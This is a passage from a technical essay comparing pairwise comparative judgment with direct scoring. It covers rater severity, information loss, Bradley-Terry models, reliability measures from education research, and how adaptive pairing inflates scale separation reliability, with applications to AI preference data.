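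In *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, Gill (2022) compared examiners' direct choices between pairs of exam scripts with the scripts' original marks, which usually came from a different examiner for each script in the pair. The original marks agreed better than the direct choices with the candidates' marks on other papers in the same subject in 16 of 20 data sets.

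This is good evidence against the idea that people are generally better at comparing than at scoring, but it doesn't show that a quick score is better than a quick choice. The examiners who gave the marks followed a marking scheme, and Gill also used marks to measure success, which may have favoured marking. *Is It All Relative?*, a review of ratings of people, came to the opposite conclusion, that comparative ratings of things like job performance are more valid than absolute ones.

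### What a comparison removes

Even if people are no better at comparing, comparisons have a statistical advantage. Let the score that rater $j$ gives output $i$ be

$$y_{ij} = q_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the output's quality, $s_j$ is the rater's leniency (negative for a severe rater) and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Suppose that these are independent and that severity and noise have variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If rater 1 scores output 1 and rater 2 scores output 2, the difference is

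$$y_{11} - y_{22} = (q_1 - q_2) + (s_1 - s_2) + (e_{11} - e_{22})$$

When two raters each score one output, the difference between their scores has an error variance of $2\sigma_s^2 + 2\sigma_e^2$, where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of rater severity and $\sigma_e$ is that of random noise. If one rater scores both outputs, that rater's severity $s_1$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving $2\sigma_e^2$. For example, if both standard deviations are one point and output 1 is one point better, output 1 gets the higher score 69% of the time with two raters and 76% of the time with one.

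This advantage comes from having the same rater judge both outputs. The rater's severity cancels out just as well when they score each output as when they choose between the two.

Developers can also remove severity afterwards by standardising the scores. The simplest way is to subtract the average score that the rater gave to $k$ other outputs. Severity cancels, but the average brings in the luck of which outputs the rater happened to get, so $\sigma_s^2$ gives way to

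$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}{k}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance in quality between outputs. If all three variances equal 1, subtracting the average of 20 other outputs reduces the severity variance from 1 to 0.1. With two other outputs there is no gain, and with one the correction does harm. This may help to explain an experience that Wang and Shah quote from the chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who found adjusting for reviewers "significantly harmful". Standardising also assumes that each rater gets a random share of the outputs. If one rater gets all the good ones, it removes real differences in quality.

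How a rater spaces scores along the scale also doesn't affect which output they choose, as long as their scores would put the outputs in the right order. Subtracting a rater's average score doesn't remove differences in spacing.

But asking raters to choose between two outputs doesn't remove every source of disagreement. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* cites a worry that people can't keep two long texts in mind at once. They may then judge each one against an internal standard, or let the first affect how they read the second.

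### What a choice loses

Asking for a bare choice throws away the size of the difference. In Thurstone's model, a rater's impression of the difference between two outputs follows a normal distribution, here with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If they report the difference itself, the statistical information about $\delta$ is $1/\tau^2$. This is Fisher information, and doubling it halves the variance of the best estimate in large samples. If they report only which output is better, the information is

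$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\tau^2\,\Phi(z)\,[1-\Phi(z)]}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. For two equally good outputs, $\varphi(0)^2 = 1/(2\pi)$ and $\Phi(0)[1-\Phi(0)] = 1/4$, so the choice keeps $2/\pi$ of the information, or 64%. It keeps less when the outputs are further apart, because the result becomes predictable:

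| True difference, in units of $\tau$ | Better output wins | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Rounding scores also loses some information. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, rounding to whole points adds about 8% to its variance. Letting raters say whether an output is "slightly" or "much" better recovers most of the information lost when they only pick the better one. With four options and well-placed boundaries, the share of information kept for two equally good outputs rises from 64% to 88%, though raters may then disagree about what "much" means.

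If one rater would otherwise score both outputs, asking for a choice loses at least 36% of the information and removes no extra severity. The choice is worth asking for only if comparing is less noisy than scoring. For outputs of similar quality, the standard deviation of the noise must be at least 20% lower. If different raters would score the two outputs and the noise is the same in both formats, a choice gives more information when the severity variance is more than 57% of the noise variance ($\pi/2 - 1$).

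With more outputs, scores have another advantage, because each score helps to place an output against all the others. Take ten outputs of similar quality and one choice for each of the 45 pairs. The estimated difference between any two outputs rests on one direct comparison and eight indirect routes through a third output. Each indirect route is worth half a comparison, so there are five comparisons' worth in all. The table shows how many scores, each from a different rater, would give equally precise differences:

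| Severity variance ÷ noise variance | Scores needed to match 45 choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 48 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 95 |

If making a choice takes a rater as long as giving a score, choices are better once this ratio passes about 0.4. But 45 choices require reading 90 outputs, so if the time depends on the amount of reading, the ratio has to pass about 1.8. If the developer can correct the scores for rater severity, the top row applies and scoring is better under either assumption about time, unless comparing is less noisy.

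In simulations, *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) found that comparisons did only slightly better than ratings at the same budget. It also describes a setting in which using both works better than using either alone.

### Can scores help when nobody knows how severe the raters are?

Wang and Shah prove that scores can carry information beyond each rater's ordering even when raters use the scale in unknown ways, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. In their basic case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. With only one score per reviewer, there are no rankings to compare, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Always picking the paper with the higher score doesn't reliably do better, because if one reviewer is much more lenient, the paper they review always wins.

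Their solution is to pick the higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with the gap $g$ between the scores, such as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the rule is right 72% of the time. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, and the rule is right 36% of the time. The average is 54%, which is better than guessing because the gap between the scores is always wider when the higher score belongs to the better paper.

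The advantage can be tiny, whereas a single reviewer who read both papers would always order them correctly in this noiseless model. So the theorem is a reason to keep scores that have already been collected, but not to prefer scores to comparisons. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, in which people's scores may not match the order they would choose.

### Is comparing less noisy than scoring?

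Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They ran seven experiments with 100 people each. At random, each person either gave a number for every item or saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices, so that they could count errors in the same way for both groups:

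| Task | Errors, choosing | Errors, scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
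| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the "errors" there are disagreements between people. Choosing between two items was faster, and it was more accurate or more consistent in every task. Part of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers, since each pair needs only one answer.

Differences in severity between raters can't explain these results, because the researchers compared each person's numbers only with that person's other numbers. Choosing seems to have been less noisy than scoring, as it must be to beat scores from the same rater. But the gap was small for taglines and search relevance, the two tasks most like judging AI outputs. It was largest for distances between cities, where people may have had little idea what number to give.

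Choices can produce fewer errors per judgment and still yield a worse scale, because each choice carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated whole scales from five scorers or five choosers at a time, for the three tasks where this was possible. The average squared error for city distances was 0.168 with choices and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.358 with choices and 0.350 with scores. Choices did slightly better for piano notes, but the results varied so much between samples that the difference means little. Choices gave a better rank order in all three tasks.

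Shah and colleagues also prove that the error falls at the same rate in both formats as the number of judgments grows, so the better format depends on the noise and not on the budget. However, the upper and lower limits they prove for the error from choices differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so we can't use them to work out how much less noisy choices must be to be the better format. Shah and colleagues recommend a small pilot of both formats on items with known answers. Most AI outputs have no known answers, so a developer would have to measure how often raters agree instead, which can't detect mistakes the raters share.

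## How reliable is comparative judgment of student work?

Shah and colleagues' tasks were quick, and most had correct answers. Student essays are more like AI outputs, because they take minutes to read and even experienced examiners disagree about them. Education researchers have used comparative judgment (CJ) on student work often enough to show how reliable the resulting scales are and how much of the raters' time CJ takes.

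### From random pairs to a scale

*Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers anonymise the essays, choose one broad question, such as which essay is the better piece of writing, and recruit several raters, who usually need no training. Each rater sees pairs of essays on a screen and picks one from each pair. Most studies pair the essays at random but show every essay about equally often. Others use earlier results to choose the next pair, which can inflate the reliability figures.

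Raters see only a small share of the possible pairs. A common guideline is to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are essays. That means 1,000 comparisons for 100 essays, which form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 essays, which form 499,500 pairs.

Software then fits the Bradley-Terry model. If essay $i$ has the value $u_i$ in logits, call $w_i = e^{u_i}$ its strength. The program starts with a rough guess based on wins and losses, then repeatedly replaces each strength with

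$$\frac{W_i}{\sum_j \frac{N_{ij}}{w_i + w_j}}$$

until the numbers stop changing. Here $W_i$ is the number of comparisons that essay $i$ won and $N_{ij}$ is the number of times it met essay $j$. Suppose an essay wins six comparisons out of ten. If all its opponents have a strength of 1, its own strength settles at 1.5, or 0.41 logits. If they all have a strength of 3, it settles at 4.5, or 1.50 logits. An essay therefore doesn't lose out by meeting strong opponents.

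Each value also has a standard error, which shows how precise it is:

$$SE_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}}$$

The sum runs over all the essay's comparisons, and $p$ is the fitted probability that the essay wins each one. A comparison with an equally good essay adds 0.25, while one that the essay had a 91% chance of winning adds only 0.08 because the result was nearly certain.

### What scale separation reliability measures

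Some of the variation between the fitted values is real and some is error. Scale separation reliability (SSR) estimates the real share:

$$SSR = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD$ is the standard deviation of the fitted values and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. If $SD$ is 2.0 and $MSE$ is 0.8, SSR is (4 − 0.8)/4 = 0.80. Doubling the number of comparisons would roughly halve $MSE$ to 0.4. The real variance would still be 3.2, so SSR would rise to 3.2/(3.2 + 0.4), or about 0.89.

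This formula doesn't account for who made which choice. Disagreement between raters does lower SSR indirectly, because essays that win with some raters and lose with others end up closer together on the scale. But one person could make every comparison by a consistent but very unusual standard and produce a high SSR. That SSR would show that this person's choices fit a scale, but not whether anyone else would make the same choices.

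Split-half reliability tests agreement more directly, because the two halves will produce different scales if their raters have different standards. Researchers typically repeat the random split 100 times and report the median correlation. Jones and Davies prefer this measure because it is easier to interpret, though without a correction it underestimates the reliability of the full set.

### How many comparisons are enough?

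Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues analysed 49 comparative judgement exercises in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019). They found that an essay or other item must appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Experts and students judging their peers were more likely than novices to reach the point where further comparisons add very little.

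Their data came only from education and from a single CJ platform. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) draws on a wider range of data. The team requested the original data from 102 papers and obtained 101 datasets from 41 papers, including some extra reports suggested by the researchers they contacted. About a quarter of the datasets came from outside education, including comparisons of soft drinks and of images of solar eruptions. The median dataset had 40 items and 22 raters.

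Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten comparisons for every item. Since each comparison involves two items, each item then appears in 20. Papers in this field count in both ways, which makes their guidelines easy to misread. The table puts them on the same footing:

| Guideline | Target SSR | Appearances per essay | Comparisons for 100 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues | 0.70 | 10–14 | 500–700 |
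| Kinnear and colleagues | 0.80 | at least 20 | at least 1,000 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 0.90 | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 |

Kinnear and colleagues call their advice more lenient than the earlier guideline, but this is true only for a target of 0.90. For a target of 0.80, the two analyses are consistent.

Both teams found that the number of comparisons per item matters, but it explains only 28% of the variation in SSR across the 64 datasets that Kinnear and colleagues knew to have used non-adaptive pairing. Three datasets had an SSR below 0.80 even though each item appeared in more than 100 comparisons. In these, members of the public chose between samples of cold-brew coffee, ice cream or pizza, and more comparisons don't remove differences in people's preferences.

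Kinnear and colleagues also advise researchers to treat 0.80, not the usual 0.70, as the lowest acceptable SSR. Across all 101 datasets, the median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half correlation was 0.79. SSR was above 0.70 in 95% of the datasets, but the split-half correlation was in only 67%. In the worst case, nine novice raters produced an SSR of 0.76 and a split-half correlation of 0.26.

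Having fewer comparisons in each half explains only part of this gap. The line that Kinnear and colleagues fitted to the 64 datasets predicts a split-half correlation of 0.38 when SSR is 0.70. Correcting for the halved data with the Spearman-Brown formula raises this to about 0.55, which is the correlation to expect if a study that just reaches the old threshold is repeated with a new group of the same size. At an SSR of 0.80, the same calculation gives 0.73. The correction is approximate because the formula was developed for tests made up of separate questions, but it supports the higher threshold.

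Even an SSR above 0.80 does not guarantee that different groups of raters will agree closely. Kinnear and colleagues calculated SSR from half of each dataset's raters and compared it with the correlation between the two halves. When SSR was above 0.80, the correlation was above 0.70 in 32 of 35 datasets. But most of these datasets had an SSR well above 0.80. Of the nine between 0.80 and 0.85, seven had a correlation above 0.70.

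### Comparative judgment against rubrics

The usual alternative in schools is a rubric, a list of criteria that a rater scores one by one. Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017), in *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking* (Assessing texts with rubrics or by pairwise comparison), randomly assigned raters to one method or the other. Both groups judged the same 35 argumentative essays by Flemish students aged 16 and 17. The two methods took a similar amount of time to reach a stable rank order, not counting the time needed to write the 20-criterion rubric or set up the comparative judgment exercise.

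Two earlier studies that Coertjens and colleagues review reached different conclusions about whether CJ saves time. Pollitt had 54 raters compare 1,000 portfolios of two texts each. This took about 25 minutes per portfolio, while marking one with a rubric took 15 to 20 minutes, so CJ was quicker than marking everything twice. His SSR of 0.90 may be too high because he paired the portfolios adaptively. McMahon and Jones used 154 sets of short answers about a chemistry experiment. One person marked them all with a brief rubric in 3 hours, while CJ took five people about 14 hours in total and gave an SSR of 0.87. McMahon and Jones could not calculate the rubric's reliability from only one set of marks.

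Whether comparative judgment saves time seems to depend on the rubric. A rater can score a short answer on a few criteria in just over a minute, which leaves little time to save. Scoring an essay on 20 criteria takes much longer, so quick choices between pairs of essays are more likely to save time.

A company that sells CJ reports better figures for it. Its blog post *Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking!* (Wheadon, 2018) describes a study of history exams by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. According to the post, CJ reached the reliability of double marking after only five judgments per script, far fewer than either meta-analysis would suggest for a highly reliable scale. However, double marking of essays may itself not be very reliable.

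A rubric and a CJ exercise can also rank the same essays differently. In *Assessing the Quality of Argumentative Texts*, Landrieu and colleagues (2022) assessed 130 student essays with CJ, with a rubric and with a single overall score. Each essay appeared in an average of 16.6 comparisons. Agreement between the three sets of results was only low to moderate. Random error would account for some of the disagreement, but a high SSR doesn't mean that another method would give the same ranking.

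### Does the advantage come only from extra judgments?

Studies often compare a comparative judgment (CJ) scale based on many judgments of each essay with a single examiner's mark. Averaging many examiners' marks would also improve reliability. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) argue that CJ works because it combines many judgments and adjusts statistically for severity.

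Benton and Gallacher tested the idea on 150 English essays written for GCSEs (exams that students in England take at about 16). Seventeen examiners had each marked all the essays, and a separate group of 16 had compared them in random pairs, with each essay appearing in an average of 13.4 comparisons. Benton and Gallacher then created an artificial CJ exercise from the marks. For every pair in the real exercise, they looked up the marks that one examiner had given the two essays and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner, breaking ties at random. The artificial exercise therefore had as many choices as the real one, but none of them came from directly comparing two essays.

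Because SSR and the usual reliability figures for marks aren't on the same scale, Benton and Gallacher judged each method by how well its scores correlated with the students' other results:

| Method | Correlation with English coursework | Correlation with English literature | Examiner time per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 0.48 | 0.54 | 7 min |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner | 0.51 | 0.58 | 7 min |
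| Two marks, adjusted | 0.58 | 0.65 | 14 min |
| Real CJ | 0.57 | 0.61 | 23 min |
| Artificial CJ | 0.56 | 0.65 | 94 min |
| Average of 17 marks | 0.66 | 0.74 | 119 min |

Real CJ did better than a single mark, and Benton and Gallacher note that Steedle and Ferrara found an advantage of similar size in 2016. But real CJ did no better overall than artificial CJ, even though its raters had experience of marking this exam paper and the 17 examiners did not. Seeing two essays together therefore doesn't seem to have improved the raters' decisions, but with fewer than 130 students in each correlation, the study could have missed a small benefit.

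CJ looks better when time is considered. Each artificial choice required two marks, which took about 14 minutes. Each real choice took raters 3.5 minutes and was about as useful. If a developer only needs a choice, asking raters for it directly is much faster than deriving it from careful marks.

But the average of all 17 marks predicted the other results much better than the artificial choices did, probably because turning marks into wins and losses discards the size of the gaps between them. Two adjusted marks did at least as well as real CJ and took about 60% as long. The marking times are rough, since Benton and Gallacher estimated them from a questionnaire. Even so, the objection holds up well for these essays. CJ was more reliable than a single mark mainly because it collected more judgments, and its strength was that each judgment was quick.

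That raises the possibility that quick scores could work as well as quick choices. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested this with 15 GCSE examiners. They simplified the usual marking scheme so that an examiner gave each essay only two scores, one from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and another from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. Examiners also compared pairs of essays and ranked packs of ten. Each method used a different set of 150 essays, chosen to have the same spread of original marks. The last column below is the correlation with the students' marks on a similar essay in another exam:

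| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marking scheme | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
| Quick scores | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Quick scores | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CJ | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CJ | 16 | 487 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 packs | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 7.5 packs | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

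Comparing two essays took 3.65 minutes and quick-scoring one took 3.13 minutes, so examiners spent less time per essay when comparing. But comparative judgment (CJ) needed many more judgments, and it took three times as long as quick scoring to reach a reliability of 0.84. Walland and Benton warn that these reliability figures, too, aren't strictly comparable. CJ took about twice as long as quick scoring to reach a correlation of 0.71 with the other essay. The differences in this correlation between CJ, quick scoring and ranking were not statistically significant, so the study's evidence that quick scoring takes less time overall is stronger than its evidence that quick scoring is more accurate.

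A high reliability figure can be misleading. With 7.5 packs per essay, ranking had the highest reliability in the study, but it predicted the other essay about as well as one ordinary mark did. This may be partly because the essays in this set were slightly harder to predict to begin with. Another possible reason is that the statistical model treats a ranking of ten essays as nine successive choices. One examiner made all nine, so the model would count an unusual personal standard as repeated evidence.

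### What changes when the items are AI outputs

A CJ exercise usually has one set of essays, and raters can compare any essay with any other. Preference datasets instead have thousands of prompts with a few answers each, and raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt is in effect a tiny CJ exercise. For sets of five items or fewer, Jones and Davies suggest that ranking the whole set may work better than comparing pairs.

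AI feedback datasets also have far fewer judgments per item. Under the guideline of ten comparisons per item, 10,000 prompts with two answers each would need 200,000 comparisons, or 20 per pair, but many developers collect only one per pair. The privacy dataset described earlier has more labels per pair than most, but each message still appears in only about 2.6 comparisons on average.

A single comparison gives very little information about an individual answer. Even if the value of the other answer were known exactly, the standard error would be at least 2 logits, as large as the standard deviation of the essays in the SSR example. A developer also cannot calculate a sensible SSR, because an answer that wins its only comparison has no finite value and each prompt's scale has its own arbitrary zero.

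Answers from one model may also be closer in quality than essays from a whole year group. If the true values of the answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, an answer one standard deviation above average beats an average one 62% of the time. An SSR of 0.80 would then require a mean squared error of 0.0625. Since a comparison adds at most 0.25 to the sum in the standard error formula, each answer would have to appear in at least 64 comparisons, whereas the minimum for each essay in the SSR example is five.

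Education researchers sometimes ask raters to compare answers to different exam questions and choose, for example, the one that shows more mathematical ability. Developers could similarly put answers to different prompts on one scale by asking raters whether an answer about storing eggs does its job better than an answer about filing taxes. This would work only if raters could make such comparisons consistently. To find out, a developer would need several raters to judge the same pairs, as with ordinary preferences between two answers to one prompt.

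## Does choosing the pairs adaptively raise reliability or only appear to?

Random pairing wastes some of the raters' time on very unequal pairs, whose results are predictable. Adaptive comparative judgment (ACJ) uses the results so far to avoid such pairs, so it should need fewer comparisons. Early ACJ studies reported reliabilities of 0.95 and above, but much of that reliability was an artifact of adaptive pairing. Choosing pairs this way spreads the estimated scores further apart, and the extra spread raises scale separation reliability (SSR) as if it reflected real differences in quality.

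### How the algorithm chooses pairs

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the system that Alastair Pollitt and others built for a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. Judges work in rounds and compare every piece of work at least once per round. The software pairs pieces at random in the first round. In the next three, as in a Swiss chess tournament, each win earns a point and the software pairs pieces that have the same number of points. After the fourth round and every later one, it fits the Bradley-Terry model to give each piece a provisional value, then pairs pieces with similar values.

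Similar pieces make good pairs because a comparison gives the most information, $p(1-p)$ in the standard error formula, when either piece is equally likely to win. But such pairs are hard to judge, so Pollitt's team aimed for a gap of 0.67 logits. At that gap, the better piece wins about two times in three, and the comparison still gives 90% of the maximum information.

Kimbell uses four portfolios to show how adaptive pairing reduces the number of comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then A would almost certainly beat D, so judges can skip that comparison. This reasoning is safe only if the results reflect real differences. If all four portfolios are equally good, the three comparisons will still come out this way one time in eight, and A will beat D only half the time.

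Pollitt's team expected savings like those of computerised tests that adapt to the student, which can need half as many questions. How much ACJ can really save depends on how widely the work varies. The table assumes that quality follows a normal distribution and compares random pairs with perfectly matched ones:

| True standard deviation (logits) | Information from an average random pair, as a share of the maximum | Most that matching could multiply it by |
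|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 48% | 2.1 |
| 3.0 | 35% | 2.9 |

Adaptive comparative judgment can halve the number of comparisons if the standard deviation of the pieces' quality is about 2 logits, but it saves few if the pieces are close in quality.

### The early results

In the Goldsmiths project, 28 judges compared 357 design and technology portfolios. They made 3,416 comparisons over 17 rounds, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs, and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95.

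Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays on managing river floods. Their 23 judges, who were teachers and examiners, each made about 150 comparisons, and each essay was compared only 12 or 13 times. That many comparisons per essay would give a reliability of about 0.70 with random pairs, according to Verhavert and colleagues' guideline.

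The SSR of 0.97 also implies very large differences in quality between the essays. With 12 or 13 comparisons per essay, the standard error formula gives a mean squared error of at least 0.32. An SSR of 0.97 then requires the fitted values to have a standard deviation of at least 3 logits. If those values were right, an essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average one at least 95% of the time. That is hard to believe for short essays on one question, from an exam paper on which examiners had agreed unevenly about essay questions in the past.

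### High reliability from random judgments

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive comparative judgment (ACJ) with random data and obtained scale separation reliability (SSR) values above 0.8. A scale built from random choices has no true reliability, so the adaptive method alone produced these values.

Pollitt objected that the simulations didn't resemble real judging. That is a fair objection, since real judges don't choose at random. But the high reliabilities and wide scales of earlier ACJ studies can't show what real judging looks like, because the dispute is about whether adaptive pairing inflated them.

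*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) answered the objection with real judges and essays. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reanalyses the data and gives more detail on the design. Eighteen examiners compared 150 GCSE English essays in adaptively chosen pairs, and 16 others compared the same essays in random pairs. The first group also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pairing. Some of these pairs were very unequal, so the comparisons showed how far apart the essays really were.

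| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Reported SSR | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| SSR after the all-against-all check | 0.82 | not applicable |
| Standard deviation of fitted values (logits) | 4.65 | 1.77 |

The scale from random pairs nevertheless correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for another essay by each student.

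A rise from 0.70 to 0.97 is far more than adaptive pairing could achieve. The ratio $SSR/(1-SSR)$ compares real variance with error variance, so it grows in proportion to the information collected. It is 2.3 at an SSR of 0.70 and 32 at 0.97. Even allowing for the extra comparisons, each adaptive comparison would need to provide about 13 times as much information as a random one. Hamilton and Tawn estimated a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits from the combined data, and at that spread a perfectly matched pair provides only 1.7 times as much information as a random one. That would raise an SSR of 0.70 to about 0.80, close to the corrected figure of 0.82. Adaptive pairing may therefore have brought a real gain, though the two exercises used different judges and the gain didn't appear in the correlations with marks.

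Kimbell reports that the company that ran the ACJ software had two separate teams of judges rank the same International Baccalaureate essays. SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' results correlated at only 0.64. SSR isn't always inflated that much. Two studies of mathematics work used the same algorithm and found an SSR of around 0.9, and separate teams' results correlated at 0.86 and 0.87.

Kinnear and colleagues found the same pattern across many studies. Among exercises with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, SSR averaged 0.92 in 19 adaptive ones and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive ones. These exercises differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show how much adaptive pairing inflates SSR. Kinnear and colleagues' advice to accept an SSR of 0.80 doesn't extend to ACJ, because they left out adaptive exercises when they checked SSR against the agreement between halves of a panel.

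### Why the scale stretches

Under adaptive pairing, early luck influences which pairs come later. Suppose two groups of essays are equally good, but in the first few rounds each essay in group A happens to win three of its four comparisons with essays in group B. If the model treats the essays within each group as equal, it puts the groups $\ln 3 = 1.10$ logits apart. Under random pairing, A and B essays would keep meeting and split their later comparisons evenly. After eight more comparisons, each A essay's record against B would be 7 to 5, and the gap would shrink to 0.34. An adaptive algorithm instead pairs A essays with each other and B essays with each other, so the gap stays at 1.10 however long the judging lasts. In practice the groups overlap and some correction happens, but slowly.

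Hamilton and Tawn describe what happens when two strong essays in the same group are compared. One has to win, and its estimated value then rises steeply because it beat a strong opponent. With enough comparisons between the two, the model would estimate them as close, but most exercises have too few. Hamilton and Tawn also show that a given set of results produces the same estimates whether the pairs were adaptive or random. Adaptive pairing does harm by making extreme sets of results more likely.

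There is a further way to see why close pairs can't correct the problem. Suppose the true gap between two essays is $d$ and the fitted scale multiplies every gap by $s$. The model then predicts that the better essay wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-sd}}$$

If $d$ is zero, this is 50% whatever the value of $s$, so a comparison between equally good essays can't reveal any stretching. For an unstretched scale, where $s = 1$, the information that a comparison gives about $s$ is $d^2p(1-p)$. This is highest at a gap of about 2.4 logits:

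| Gap (logits) | Better essay wins | Information about the gap, as a share of the maximum | Information about stretching, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.67 | 66% | 90% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 60% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 28% | nearly 100% |

The original algorithm aimed for the second row. It separated neighbours on the scale well but collected little evidence about the scale's overall length.

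The extra length then inflates SSR. In the earlier example, fitted values with a standard deviation of 2.0 and a mean squared error of 0.8 gave an SSR of 0.80. If the standard deviation rises to 4.0 and the error stays the same, SSR becomes (16 − 0.8)/16 = 0.95, although the raters are no more consistent. In Vitello and Bramley's study, the adaptive scale was about three times as long as the scale from all the data combined.

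### Can the method be repaired?

Kimbell summarises work that Rangel-Smith and Lynch did for the software company. They proposed leaving a larger gap between the two pieces in a pair. They simulated exercises with 100 pieces and found that SSR was too high in the first ten rounds, and that adaptive pairing inflated it when judges were inconsistent. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 logits with at least 15 rounds, or 2.5 logits with at least 12.

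Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 logits was sensible and that 15 rounds should then remove the inflation. The stretching column above shows why a wider gap helps, but the column beside it shows that pairs further apart carry less information. Bramley thought 1.9 logits was a realistic standard deviation, and at that spread an average random pair carries 50% of the maximum information. A pair 1.5 logits apart carries 60%, and one 2.5 logits apart carries only 28%. Widening the gap therefore gives up most or all of the efficiency gain that justified adaptive pairing. Bramley also asked Kimbell whether adaptivity was worth it, given that random pairs are safe and only somewhat slower.

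Hamilton and Tawn keep the close pairs and change how the model estimates the values. Most software already uses a penalty that pulls extreme values inwards, and a widely used one moves each essay's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons. This barely helps in ACJ, where most essays win about half of their comparisons anyway because they meet opponents of their own level. Hamilton and Tawn prefer a penalty that adds a tiny fraction of an imaginary win and an equal fraction of a loss against every other essay, including the very unequal ones that the algorithm avoids. They applied both penalties to Vitello and Bramley's data and calculated the standard deviation of the fitted values:

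| Estimation method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Widely used penalty | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary results, weaker version | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary results, stronger version | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The stronger version brings the scale from adaptive pairs back to a plausible length but seems to compress the scale from random pairs too much. So the right strength depends on how adaptive the pairing was, and an analyst can't be sure of the right strength in advance.

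Their other remedy estimates the stretching directly. The analyst treats the fitted values as true, simulates new exercises with the same pairing rules, and measures how far the values drift outwards on average. Subtracting that drift from the original values removed nearly all the bias in simulations of Swiss pairing. But the method requires the exact pairing rules, which weren't available for Vitello and Bramley's data, so Hamilton and Tawn couldn't use it there.

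Another approach is to change how the algorithm picks pairs. Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, used a rule that Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma proposed in 2020. It picks the essay with the largest standard error and draws an opponent at random, favouring essays with similar values. The less certain the essay's value is, the wider the range of likely opponents, so later pairings depend less on chance results in early comparisons.

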